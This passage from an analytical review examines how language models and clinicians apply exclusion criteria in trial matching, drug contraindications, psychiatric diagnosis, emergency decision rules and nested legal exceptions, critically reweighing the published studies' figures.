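Results for whole trials are less reassuring. Jin and colleagues tested how well the share of exclusion criteria that GPT-4 marked "excluded" could separate ineligible trials from eligible ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen ineligible trial has a higher share than a randomly chosen eligible one, counting ties as half. The AUROC was 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

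If GPT-4 had never marked an exclusion in an eligible trial, a score of 0.65 would mean that it had marked one in only about 30% of the ineligible trials:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65.

The other 70% may include patients who were ineligible because they failed an inclusion criterion, not because an exclusion applied. One of the three patient collections had no separate label for excluded patients. Still, the result shows that 100% accuracy on clear exclusions in one sample does not make a system good at rejecting unsuitable trials. Combining all of GPT-4's labels and scores raised the AUROC to 0.80.

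For *TrialMatchAI*, experts reviewed 950 judgements by a fine-tuned version of Phi-4, a small open model. The patients were synthetic.

| Kind of criterion | Label | Reported as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Met | 88.8% |
| Inclusion | Not met | 91.1% |
| Exclusion | Violated | 89.7% |
| Exclusion | Not violated | 96.9% |

These figures are similar for the two kinds of criterion, but it is unclear what they are percentages of. If 89.7% is a percentage of the exclusions that really held, the model missed about 10% of them. If it is a percentage of the criteria that the model labelled "violated", the missed exclusions are among the 3.1% of "not violated" labels that were wrong.

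Under the second reading, the model could have missed many more exclusions. Suppose it labels 100 exclusion criteria "violated" and 900 "not violated". About 90 of the first group are real exclusions. If the 28 errors in the second group are all missed exclusions, the model has missed 28 of 118, or 24%. A further test of *TrialMatchAI* checked only the criteria the model had labelled "met" and reported the percentage labelled correctly, which makes the second reading plausible for the main test too.

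Claessens and colleagues compared three models with oncologists on 341 pairs of a patient and a trial. The models were GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, and the much smaller Mistral 7B. The published table appears to have swapped its columns for the two kinds of error, because the counts match the reported percentages only if they change places. With that correction, the results are:

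| Model | Eligible pairs wrongly rejected | Ineligible pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 29 of 180 (16%) | 13 of 161 (8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 of 180 (17%) | 12 of 161 (7%) |
| Mistral 7B | 14 of 180 (8%) | 12 of 161 (7%) |

GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were about twice as likely to reject a suitable patient as to accept an unsuitable one. If they were ignoring exclusion clauses, one would expect the opposite. But some of these errors will have come from inclusion criteria, and wrong judgements on two criteria can still lead to the right decision about the trial.

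The models made more errors on longer criteria and had trouble with relevant past events and recently resolved conditions. This could affect exclusions, which often depend on the patient's history. Claessens and colleagues had removed criteria that the reports didn't cover, such as those about blood samples, so the models weren't tested on some of the hardest cases of missing information. The models took about three hours to do work that took the oncologists 44.7, which explains the interest in using them despite these errors.

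*Real-world validation of a multimodal LLM-powered pipeline* sorts criteria by subject instead. Accuracy was 87% on 1,112 criteria about safety or risk, many of which are probably exclusions, and 88% on 886 criteria about the disease under study. These similar scores also give no sign of a special weakness with exclusions, but if most exclusions don't apply to the patients, a model can miss many of the ones that do and still have high overall accuracy.

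More studies could report separate scores for cases where an exclusion applies. One reason they don't may be that they address a different problem. Of the 31 studies in *A systematic review of trial-matching pipelines using large language models* (2025), only four dealt solely with individual criteria, although others combined that with different tasks. According to the review, requiring a perfect match on every criterion often rejects patients who might be eligible in practice. One study improved its matching by giving important criteria more weight. That is sensible for producing a list of trials to consider, but a patient who matches enough other criteria can still score well despite an exclusion that should rule them out.

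### Following treatment guidelines

A treatment guideline sets out which patients should get a treatment and may list contraindications, conditions that make the treatment unsafe. Contraindications are exclusion clauses, but studies of whether models follow guidelines rarely score them separately.

*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tested the models of the time on 2,400 real cases of four abdominal diseases. According to the review *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, the models did not follow guidelines and failed to interpret laboratory results. Their answers also depended on the order and amount of information they received. Sensitivity to order is a particular problem for exclusions, since a contraindication could be anywhere in a long record. However, the failure to follow guidelines does not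 show how often models missed contraindications, because a model can also depart from a guideline by skipping a recommended test.

The same review describes a study by Oniani and colleagues in which giving models the relevant guideline made them follow it significantly more often in simulated cases. At least part of the problem therefore came from models relying on their recall of the rules.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, both from 2025. The researchers revealed 29 published cases in stages, starting with basics such as age and symptoms and then adding examination findings and test results. With all the relevant information, the models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But more than 80% of the time they failed to produce an adequate differential diagnosis,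 the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms so far.

Doctors use that list to decide what to rule out. If a model's list omits a blood clot in the lung, for example, nothing prompts the model to check for the facts that would distinguish one from pneumonia. A weak list could therefore lead to missed exclusions in practice. The study doesn't test this, because the researchers gave the models the next set of findings however poor their lists were. Published cases, like the psychiatric teaching cases, also tend to include the fact that settles the diagnosis.

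### Following a guideline that leaves out the contraindications

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing contraindications in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to help choose between two treatments for intensive care patients who were struggling to breathe: a high-flow nasal cannula, which delivers oxygen through the nose, and noninvasive ventilation, which pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tight mask. The model received a summary of the guidelines, recent measurements, notes from the previous 72 hours and another program's recommendation, which it could correct.

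Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. They judged that 19 of the model's recommendations (95%) matched the guidelines, but they agreed overall with only 13 (65%). In some of the disputed cases, they pointed to possible contraindications to the mask that the model had not recognised, such as vomiting blood, an altered mental state or right-sided heart failure. A patient who vomits into a tight mask can inhale the vomit. Eleven of the 20 cases contained an error or omission, and the reviewers judged that two of those could cause severe harm or death.

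The published table of guideline criteria lists when to use the mask (NIV) but not its contraindications. It also says not to start with the nasal cannula for patients with too much carbon dioxide in their blood "unless NIV is contraindicated or not tolerated". The model had to recall the contraindications to apply that exception, so its failure to apply them doesn't show that it knew them and ignored them.

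The reviewers compared recommendations with criteria that left out some of the reasons to withhold the treatment, which helps explain how a recommendation could match the guideline and still be wrong for the patient. Lu and colleagues say they left these reasons out deliberately, partly because staff have to check many of them at the bedside. They plan to have clinicians go through a list of contraindications before acting on the model's advice.

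Contraindications explain only part of the gap between 95% and 65%. In several cases either treatment was acceptable, and the physicians also disagreed with each other, individually agreeing with the model in 17, 14 and 15 of the 20 cases. Lu and colleagues chose the cases partly to be challenging, so 65% is not an estimate of how often physicians would agree with the model in ordinary use.

### Do models know the contraindications?

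A model can recall a contraindication only if it has learned it. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) searched Wikipedia and summaries of medical research for three uses and three contraindications of each of 574 drugs from a medical database. These sources mentioned 29.0% of the uses but 15.9% of the contraindications. The official labels that the US drug regulator requires mentioned both about equally often.

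Small models showed a similar gap. Rayeed and colleagues asked five versions of Qwen2.5, a 2024 model, to pick the right disease from five options. The smallest version (0.5 billion parameters) answered 31.5% of the questions about uses correctly, and the largest (14 billion) answered 49.8%. On contraindications, every version scored between 22% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing.

With harder options and "not enough information" added as a choice, some models declined to answer instead of guessing. The 8-billion-parameter Granite 3.1 got only 12.8% of the contraindication questions right but declined to answer 67.5% of them. For a question about drug safety, declining is much better than giving a wrong answer, as long as someone then looks up the right one.

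Rayeed and colleagues conclude that the models lack the facts but can use them once they have them. Their main evidence is that a passage naming the disease raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points for contraindications and 11.1 for uses. But the models were still much less accurate on contraindications in a further test, where they read an extract from the official label. When the label named the right disease, they correctly answered 87.7% of questions about uses and only 55.8% of those about contraindications.

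Part of that difference will come from what the models already knew about the uses. Still, even when the label stated the contraindication, they answered more than 40% of the questions wrong or declined to answer. Lack of coverage doesn't fully explain the memory results either. When Wikipedia included the fact, the largest Qwen2.5 model got 84.2% of the questions about uses right, but only 40.0% of those about contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles introduce a drug by its uses and put its warnings in long lists.

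Many of these "contraindications" are also warnings rather than prohibitions. Of the sentences about them that human annotators checked, more than 80% were warnings or calls for caution, and only about 10% were outright prohibitions. A doctor could reasonably prescribe a drug despite a warning, so a test that treats every warning as an exclusion would count some good decisions as errors.

Choosing a disease from a list is also different from noticing it in a patient who needs treatment. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tests the second with 2,443 simulated consultations in which the model has to choose the most suitable medicine. Half involve a contraindication and half a dangerous combination of drugs. Models did worse when the consultation implied the risk than when it stated it. For example, "I have myasthenia gravis" matches the wording of a warning about the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, but "my eyelids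 droop by evening" requires the model to infer the disease first. The prescribing tests by Hou and colleagues showed that models can fail even when the fact is stated.

Models can get a guideline's prohibitions wrong even when they don't have to apply them to a patient. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, turned a dental guideline into 26 yes-or-no questions about saving the living tissue in a decayed tooth. Four models scored between 91 and 97% in late 2025. When the right answer was "no", GPT-5 wrongly answered "yes" 15.1% of the time, compared with 1.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling Gemini that it was an experienced dentist specialising in root canals didn't change that rate, but it raised the rate of wrong "no" answers from 3.7 to 10.2%.

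GPT-5's 15.1% error rate doesn't show that it generally overlooks prohibitions. The percentages fit 14 questions whose correct answer is "no", each asked nine times, so GPT-5 gave about 19 wrong answers out of 126. Getting just two of the questions wrong every time would account for 18 of those errors.

### Whether a good rating rules out missed exclusions

The strongest evidence in the models' favour comes from *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026). The study compared five models from 2025 or earlier with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases written by nurses. Six family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 without being told the source of each answer.

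| Rating (higher is better) | Clinicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| Avoiding omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | at least 4.54 |

The models had an estimated chance of more than 90% of scoring at least 4 in most areas. Experienced physicians should have noticed treatments that were plainly unsafe for the patient and marked them down for harm, so these scores are good evidence that the models did not often miss obvious exclusions in cases like these.

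A high average rating is much weaker evidence about rare cases than about common ones. Suppose that 1 case in 20 tests an exclusion by including a contraindication, and a model misses every contraindication. Even if raters give each of those answers a 1 and every other answer a 4.7, the average is still 4.5, far above the clinicians' score.

The raters would also have to notice the mistake, and none of the 11 rating scales specifically measures whether the advice includes something this patient should not have. Agreement between raters was mostly slight to moderate, and on some scales for some models it was no better than chance, so two physicians often judged the same answer differently.

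Length may also have helped the models. Their typical answers ran from 377 to 1,015 words, while the clinicians' were about 100. A long answer can include a general warning, such as "avoid this drug in pregnancy", which may earn credit for completeness even if the answer then recommends the drug to a pregnant patient. Such an answer would state the rule without applying it, and a rater checking for omissions could easily miss the error.

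The comparison with clinicians is difficult because Mwaniki and colleagues asked the doctors to advise a nurse but prompted the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors could therefore leave out things that a nurse would know. More than half of the doctors also had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues accept that the tasks were not equivalent, and that a doctor's short answer may reflect a practical judgement about what the nurse needed.

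The researchers could use the ratings to detect missed exclusions if they marked in advance which cases contain a contraindication and reported the results for those cases separately. For each one, a rater would only need to answer whether following the advice would give the patient the contraindicated treatment.

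## Clinicians who know the criteria and do not apply them

Researchers have studied for decades why doctors depart from written guidelines. Cabana, Rand and colleagues (1999), in *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?*, reviewed 76 articles containing 120 surveys of physicians. They sorted the reasons into seven barriers and arranged them by the stage at which they arise, as physicians first learn about a guideline, then accept it and then act on it.

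| Stage | Barrier | Surveys | Median share of physicians affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Not knowing that the guideline exists | 46 | 54.5% |
| Knowledge | Not knowing what it contains | 31 | 56.5% |
| Attitudes | Disagreeing with it | 33 on specific guidelines | not reported (range 1 to 91%) |
| Attitudes | Doubting one's ability to carry it out | 19 | 13% |
| Attitudes | Doubting that it will help | 8 | 26% |
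| Attitudes | Habit | 14 | 42% |
| Behaviour | Outside obstacles, such as lack of time or a patient who refuses | 34 | not reported |

(The 54.5% for awareness is also the reported median response rate to those surveys, so it may be a copying error.)

The first two barriers are lack of knowledge, but the other five can stop a physician who knows the guideline well. For example, most American physicians knew they should advise smokers to quit and agreed with the recommendation. But this advice may raise the share of smokers who quit only from 3% to 5%. That is a large benefit across a population, yet a doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice it and may stop giving the advice.

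The percentages don't show how much of the problem is due to ignorance, because the surveys concerned different guidelines and 70 of the 120 covered only one barrier. Only three measured both awareness that a guideline existed and familiarity with its content, and in all three, more physicians lacked familiarity than awareness. A doctor can evidently know of a guideline without knowing its details, which is where the exclusion clauses usually are.

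The framework also omits physicians who know a guideline, accept it and have time to follow it, but misjudge whether an exclusion applies. Surveys would rarely detect this error because the physicians are unaware of it. To find it, researchers have to give clinicians cases with known answers.

### Using a rule without being able to recite it

Emergency physicians use the Ottawa Ankle Rules to decide who needs an X-ray after an ankle injury. Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues (2004), in *Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules*, surveyed 261 Canadian emergency physicians. All but one knew of the rules, and 90% of those said they used them always or most of the time when relevant. But only 31% could pick out the rules' five components from a list that included plausible alternatives.

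A later experiment suggests that physicians do follow the rules. In *Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making?* (Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues, 2006), 116 emergency physicians judged 20 written cases in which eight findings varied. The two findings in the rules affected the decisions of 91.6% of the physicians. Three findings that predict a fracture but aren't in the rules affected those of 12.7%, and three irrelevant findings affected those of 5%.

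If the two samples are comparable, many physicians apply a rule that they can't fully recite. The models that defined a rhyme scheme and then broke it did the reverse. However, the experiment varied only two of the five components, and a finding can affect a decision without making it correct. Use also appears less consistent in a survey of 74 physicians in Riyadh, described in the urgent care journal JUCM, where 95.9% knew the rules but only 36.5% said they applied them consistently.

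### Diagnosing ADHD in children who do not meet the criteria

Psychiatry has better experiments on misapplied criteria. In 2012, Bruchmüller, Margraf and Schneider sent 473 German therapists a description of a child and asked for a diagnosis. *Overdiagnosis of mental disorders in children and adolescents (in developed countries)*, a review, reports that 16.7% diagnosed attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in a child who did not meet the criteria. It also points out that the advantage of this design is that every therapist receives all the relevant facts, so a wrong diagnosis must come from the therapist's decision.

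Beheshti, Chavanon and colleagues (2021), in *ADHD overdiagnosis and the role of patient gender among Iranian psychiatrists*, repeated the experiment with 344 psychiatrists. Under the criteria they used, a diagnosis of ADHD required:

- six symptoms of inattention and six of hyperactivity or impulsivity
- onset before the age of seven
- impairment in at least two settings, such as home and school
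- no other disorder that explains the symptoms better

Each psychiatrist received one of four cases, in a version about either a boy or a girl.

| Case | Psychiatrists | Diagnosed ADHD | Gave another diagnosis or none | Wanted more information or only suspected ADHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every criterion | 86 | 66.3% | 5.8% | 27.9% |
| Began after age nine, and only at school | 98 | 36.7% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
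| The same, with only five symptoms | 79 | 24.1% | 59.5% | 16.5% |
| Anxiety disorder with overlapping symptoms | 81 | 12.3% | 67.9% | 19.8% |

In the second case, the symptoms began too late and appeared in only one setting. Either fact should have ruled out ADHD, yet more than a third of the psychiatrists diagnosed it. But both facts concern inclusion conditions. The anxiety case comes closest to testing an exclusion clause, and the psychiatrists did best on it. However, that child also had too few symptoms of ADHD, so a psychiatrist could reach the right answer without considering the clause. A better test would describe a child who has all twelve symptoms and another disorder that accounts for them.

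Across the three cases that failed the criteria, 25.2% of the psychiatrists diagnosed ADHD. Only 5.8% gave a different diagnosis to the child who met the criteria, and Beheshti and colleagues conclude that Iranian psychiatrists overdiagnose the disorder. That comparison counts "not enough information" and "suspected ADHD" as correct answers. Those answers would be sensible for many real referrals, but this child's case contained everything the diagnosis required. If they count as misses in that case, 33.7% of the psychiatrists failed to diagnose ADHD. The study is good evidence that psychiatrists misapply the criteria, but weaker evidence that they mostly err by overdiagnosing.

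Beheshti and colleagues also report significantly more false diagnoses for boys (29.3%) than for girls (20.8%). But the published counts give a chi-square of about 2.5, not the 5.87 reported in the text, so chance could explain the difference between boys and girls. A separate regression over all four cases did show an effect of the child's sex.

### Adding up symptoms

One explanation for such errors is that clinicians count the features that fit a disorder instead of checking each condition in turn. *Misdiagnosing bipolar disorder* supports this. In the study, 204 psychotherapists read a description of someone with bipolar disorder. The researchers varied the symptoms, but every version met the criteria. Almost 60% of the therapists still gave a wrong diagnosis. Therapists were more likely to be right when the description met more criteria, even though the diagnosis didn't require the extra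 ones.

A clinician who adds up features treats a fact that should rule out the diagnosis as making it only a little less likely. To that clinician, the teacher with six symptoms of depression and a manic episode at 26 would still look mostly like a case of depression.

The Iranian results fit this account, because false diagnoses of ADHD were rarer when the child had fewer ADHD symptoms. They also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the third case failed more criteria than the second and so gave a careful reader more chances to notice that something was wrong.

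Clinicians also act on exclusions that aren't in the manual. For *The misdiagnosis of bipolar disorder as a psychotic disorder*, Meyer and Meyer (2009) sent 142 German psychiatrists a description of a person in a manic state, and 45% did not diagnose bipolar disorder. Psychiatrists were less likely to diagnose it when the description mentioned that the patient heard voices. Hallucinations can occur in severe mania, so they don't rule out bipolar disorder.

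Evidence is mixed on whether therapists invent another exclusion by discounting manic symptoms that have an ordinary explanation, such as the patient having fallen in love. *Diagnostically irrelevant information can affect the likelihood of a diagnosis* (Bruchmüller and Meyer, 2009) found that such an explanation was one of the details that affected the diagnosis, but the later study of 204 therapists found no significant effect of a causal explanation.

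An earlier manic episode rules out a diagnosis of ordinary depression, and the clearest figures on clinicians missing this exclusion come from a hospital. *Classification of bipolar disorder in psychiatric hospital* compares the clinicians' diagnoses with an expert's. Of 42 patients with bipolar depression, the clinicians recorded 21 as having ordinary depression. They recognised nearly all the patients who were manic at the time, so the errors seem to arise when the manic episode is in the past. The comparison can't show, as a vignette could, whether the clinicians knew about the earlier episode and disregarded it or never found out.

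Other records show the opposite error. *Diagnostic Disagreements in Bipolar Disorder* cites a finding by Zimmerman and colleagues that only 43.4% of patients who reported an earlier bipolar diagnosis met the criteria in a structured interview. *Misdiagnosis, detection rate, and associated factors of severe psychiatric disorders* covers 309 patients in Ethiopia. A structured interview identified major depression in 92 of them, but clinicians had recorded that diagnosis for only 39. Clinicians had diagnosed most of the other 53 with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, either of which would normally rule out major depression.

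### Stopping at the first diagnosis that fits

A clinician may also fail to apply an exclusion clause because they never consider it. In premature closure, a clinician stops considering alternatives once a diagnosis seems to fit. A psychiatrist who settles on depression after hearing the teacher's six symptoms has no reason to ask how she was at 26.

In *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined the causes of 100 diagnostic errors. Errors in thinking contributed to 74% of the cases, and organisational problems, such as poor communication, contributed to 65%. Premature closure was the most common single cause. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon, and physicians usually went wrong in putting together what they knew.

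This is strong evidence that knowing more would not have prevented most of these errors, though the method probably exaggerates premature closure. The reviewers knew the right diagnosis, so almost any failure to consider it looked like stopping too soon. The 100 cases were also all errors, so they can't be used to estimate how often physicians stop early and are right.

Clinicians also tend to look for facts that confirm a first impression. Themantic Education's teaching page *Key Study* uses an experiment by Mendel and colleagues (2011) to illustrate how psychiatrists with a preliminary diagnosis may concentrate on information that agrees with it. To apply an exclusion clause, they must instead look for a fact that would overturn the diagnosis.

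Premature closure and adding up symptoms can lead to the same wrong diagnosis, but a reminder to ask about past mania would help only the clinician who stopped early. A clinician who adds up symptoms may already know about a past manic episode and give it too little weight.

### A head-injury rule used on the wrong patients

The Canadian CT Head Rule helps emergency doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a minor head injury. Being 65 or older is one of its high-risk factors. But the rule covers only patients who lost consciousness, had amnesia or were confused, and who are now reasonably alert. Its structure is roughly

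scan = (loss of consciousness OR amnesia OR confusion) AND (age 65 or over OR repeated vomiting OR another risk factor).

Lee, Beavers and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of the Canadian CT head rule*, say that clinicians have often read the rule as an instruction to scan anyone aged 65 or over who may have hit their head. These clinicians apply the age criterion but drop an inclusion condition. For people with trivial injuries, this has the same effect as ignoring an exclusion.

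An Australian hospital introduced a paper form that restated the entry conditions in simpler terms. Lee and colleagues compared care-home residents who came in after a fall during the same three months of the years before and after. The share who had a scan in the emergency department fell from about 57% of 233 patients to 37% of 241. The scans showed five brain bleeds in each period. Among patients seen after the change, doctors later found bleeds in two they had not scanned, compared with one missed bleed before the change. No patient in either group had brain surgery.

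The hospital told radiographers not to scan without a completed form. The form also encouraged doctors to discuss with the family whether a scan was worthwhile for a frail patient. Either measure could have reduced scanning without improving doctors' understanding of the rule. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so other changes between the two years could also have contributed. In both periods, more than half the records lacked information on whether the patient had lost consciousness, so they can't show how many of the scans the rule would have supported.

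Lee and colleagues cite a similar project in Toronto that combined staff education with a modified checklist. Scanning fell by 13.9% after three months, but after 16 months the reduction was only 8%. There, too, the original problem was that doctors applied the rule to injuries too slight for it to cover.

### Checklists and structured interviews

In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists* (Cwik, Papen and colleagues, 2016), 475 German psychotherapists diagnosed three written cases, one each of depression, generalised anxiety disorder and borderline personality disorder. About half, chosen at random, used checklists. After selecting a diagnosis, these therapists saw a list of its criteria, marked whether the case described each one, and decided whether the criteria were met. They could then change the diagnosis.

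The results are odds ratios, which compare how often therapists made each error relative to giving the correct diagnosis. A figure above 1 means the error was more common without a checklist.

| Case | Added a wrong second diagnosis | Gave the wrong diagnosis | Gave no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 2.6 | 1.8 (not significant) | 0.05 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 5.3 | 5.1 | 0.6 (not significant) |
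| Borderline personality disorder | 4.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 (not significant) |

The checklists greatly reduced unnecessary second diagnoses, the error that lowered many models' scores on resolved psychiatric cases, but they also led therapists to miss real depression. The odds ratio was 0.05, which means that if one therapist without a checklist gave no diagnosis for every 100 who were right, about 20 with a checklist gave none for every 100 who were right. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.01 to 0.21, but even a ratio of 0.21 is a large effect.

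Cwik and colleagues suggest that therapists who were unsure about a symptom became more cautious. The depression case also left out suicidal behaviour, one of the nine listed symptoms. Some therapists may have ruled out depression because that box was empty, although the manual requires only five symptoms. If so, they got the criteria from the checklist but not the rule for combining them.

Therapists who used the checklists were also more confident in their diagnoses, including in the depression case. A hospital that used confidence to identify doubtful diagnoses could therefore miss some of the new errors.

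The study has two limitations. First, more than 40% of the therapists who started the survey did not finish it, and those who did differed between the groups in age and experience, though the researchers corrected for this statistically. Second, every case described a real disorder, and none contained a detail planted to trigger an exclusion clause. The study therefore shows that a checklist can stop therapists from adding diagnoses, but not that it helps them notice an exclusion such as a past manic episode. The checklist appeared only after the therapist had chosen a diagnosis, so it wouldn't have suggested an alternative to someone who had chosen the wrong one.

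Models showed a similar trade-off when decision trees or a second check cost them some right diagnoses along with the wrong ones.

Structured interviews do more than checklists because they specify what the clinician should ask and can bring out facts the patient would not have mentioned. Their diagnoses often differ from ordinary clinical ones. Beheshti and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which agreement between the two on ADHD was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with individual studies ranging from 0.12 to 0.92. This shows that the method affects the diagnosis, but it doesn't establish how many of the clinicians' diagnoses were wrong.

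Few clinicians use these interviews routinely. In research cited by Cwik and colleagues, therapists' reasons included that their own judgement is more useful (37%) and that the interviews take too long (34%). In Cabana and colleagues' terms, the first reason is disagreement and the second is an outside obstacle, so teaching therapists the criteria again would not remove either. According to MDedge, even committed physicians need reminders because everyone forgets things, but judging by the Toronto figures, the benefit of reminders can fade.

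### How far the comparison with models goes

The human results are most useful as a baseline. If a quarter of psychiatrists diagnose ADHD in children who don't meet the criteria, a model that does the same isn't making a mistake unique to machines. But the rate ranged from 12 to 37% across the Iranian cases, so a human rate on one set of cases is a poor baseline for a model's score on another. Beheshti and colleagues published their cases in English, so researchers could easily test a model on the same ones, although they may be in a current model's training data.

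We have less evidence that the clinicians knew the rule than that the models did. Mancoridis and colleagues counted a model's errors only after it had defined the concept correctly. In the psychiatric vignette experiments, clinicians gave a diagnosis without first being tested on whether they could state the criteria. Therapists in the checklist study rated their experience with the DSM at an average of 2.5 out of 5, and Cwik and colleagues acknowledge that some may not have known the criteria for depression. Some clinicians may therefore have failed to apply the criteria because they did not know them.

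Clinicians sometimes have good reasons to depart from a rule. They may doubt that a guideline suits their patients, or a patient may refuse the treatment. A therapist might also diagnose a child who narrowly misses the criteria because the child would otherwise get no help. A model has no such stake in the outcome, but it was trained on text that clinicians wrote and may reproduce their departures from the rules even where those reasons don't apply. If so, clinicians' habits would help explain the model's errors, but testing this would require tracing the errors to its training data.

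Clinicians also get tired and run short of time, which can explain a mistake on a busy ward but not the same mistake by a model. These pressures probably don't explain much in the vignette experiments either, since a therapist answering a survey has no patients waiting, and many still got the cases wrong.

Models are much easier to test than clinicians. Each Iranian psychiatrist judged one case, so no one knows whether the same person would have diagnosed ADHD when the criteria were met and withheld it when they weren't. Even with 98 psychiatrists on the second case, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A model can judge both cases thousands of times, but those runs give a precise measurement of only one judge, whereas the 98 psychiatrists make partly different mistakes. If many hospitals use the same model, they all get the same systematic errors.

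Clinicians and models make similar errors, but a shared cause has so far not been established. A therapist who adds up symptoms and a model that keeps depression on its list of possible diagnoses after a manic episode may give the same answer for unrelated reasons. Researchers could test this by including a manic episode in every case and varying the number of depressive symptoms. If both clinicians and models diagnosed depression more often when there were more symptoms, that would be evidence that both treat the exclusion as one consideration among many.

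A clinician and a chatbot can correct each other's errors only when they miss different exclusions. Suppose that each misses 25% of exclusions, and that the clinician withdraws a diagnosis whenever either one spots a reason to. Together they miss about 6% (0.25 × 0.25) if their errors are independent, but still 25% if they always miss the same ones. They also wrongly exclude more valid cases together than either would alone. If each wrongly excludes 10%, independently, together they wrongly exclude 19%.

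Encouragingly, clinicians and models sometimes err in opposite directions, as they did when rating symptoms in the simulated interviews. But their errors will coincide if the model is given only what the clinician writes down. A psychiatrist who has settled on depression may leave the ten days at 26 out of the summary, and then neither can apply the exclusion. Giving the model the patient's own account would at least make it possible for the model to apply it.

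## Statutes and insurance policies with nested exceptions

Statutes and insurance policies often contain exceptions to their exceptions, and sometimes exceptions to those. A reader can interpret each clause correctly and still combine them incorrectly. *Confidently Wrong*, a July 2026 working paper by Paul Simpson, John Kozak and Lisa Doake of Aethis, tests language models on such rules. It compares the models with software that Aethis develops for deciding these cases.

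### Two applicants and one formula

One of the test rules comes from an invented law, the Spacecraft Crew Certification Act. Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. Those aged 60 or over are exempt unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt whatever their age or mission.

This exception chain has three levels of "unless". If A is the basic requirement, B the age exemption, C the orbital mission that cancels it and D the override for 1,000 hours, an applicant qualifies when

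(B AND NOT C) OR D OR A

is true. Any one of the three parts joined by OR is enough. C appears only beside B, so an orbital mission cancels the age exemption and has no other effect.

| | Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | Aged 60, orbital mission, 999 hours, licence |
|---|---|---|
| A: 500 hours and a licence | no | yes |
| B: aged 60 or over | no | yes |
| C: orbital mission | makes no difference | yes |
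| D: 1,000 hours | yes | no |
| Outcome | qualifies through D | qualifies through A |

The first applicant has no licence and is a year too young for the age exemption, but has just enough hours for the override. The second loses the age exemption and is an hour short of the override, but needs neither, because 999 hours and a licence meet the basic requirement.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused both applicants in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always refused the first and always accepted the second, while GPT-5.4 always accepted both. Simpson and colleagues think that models wrongly tie the 1,000-hour override to age. That would explain why the two Claude models refused the first applicant, but not why Opus 4.6 refused the second, who doesn't have 1,000 hours. Opus 4.6 may have treated the loss of an exemption as a reason to refuse, as if the rule were "A AND NOT C", but this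 is a guess because the published table gives only verdicts for these cases.

### Scores that changed under the same model name

The benchmark has 225 scenarios: 99 on two real requirements for British citizenship, 68 on the spacecraft law and 58 on an invented insurance policy for construction projects. Each prompt contained the full rule and a list of facts, such as age and flight hours, so the models didn't have to recall the rule or search for the facts. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether they can evaluate and combine clauses.

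The frontier models got every citizenship scenario right, which Simpson and colleagues take as evidence that the trouble begins with nested exceptions. That evidence is limited because almost every applicant in the scenarios qualifies. An applicant can meet one of the two requirements by passing a test, being under 18 or at least 65, having a medical exemption or benefiting from an official's discretion. The 56 scenarios combine three yes-or-no facts with seven ages, and only three describe someone who doesn't qualify, so a model that always answered "eligible" would score 95%. The models have also probably seen the citizenship rules in training, because they are real law, so those rules differ from the spacecraft law in more than the length of the exception chain.

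| Model | Spacecraft scenarios right, March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | no repeat |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not yet in the study | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | no repeat |

Opus 4.6 answered six more scenarios correctly after a few weeks, although its name had not changed and Anthropic had announced no new version. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because in March the researchers had run the seven failed scenarios ten times each, and Opus 4.6 had answered wrongly all 70 times. Over the same period, GPT-5.4 improved from 56 to 58 out of 58 on the construction policy, but Sonnet 4.6 got slightly worse on the spacecraft law.

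A developer can change the model behind a name, or its default settings, without telling users. The testing software may also have contributed to the change in scores. According to the paper, the prompt and test program stayed the same, but the script named for the original benchmark differs from the one named for the April repeat. Software had already caused one error in this project. An early version gave GPT-5.3's score as 3 of 11 insurance cases instead of 7 because the test program cut off some answers and marked them wrong. The evidence that the scores changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI changed the models.

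Either way, an insurer or a government office can't assume that a model that passed a test in March will still pass in April. It could regularly retest the model on a set of cases with known answers, but this would catch changes only in the kinds of case that the set contains.

### Refusing people who qualify

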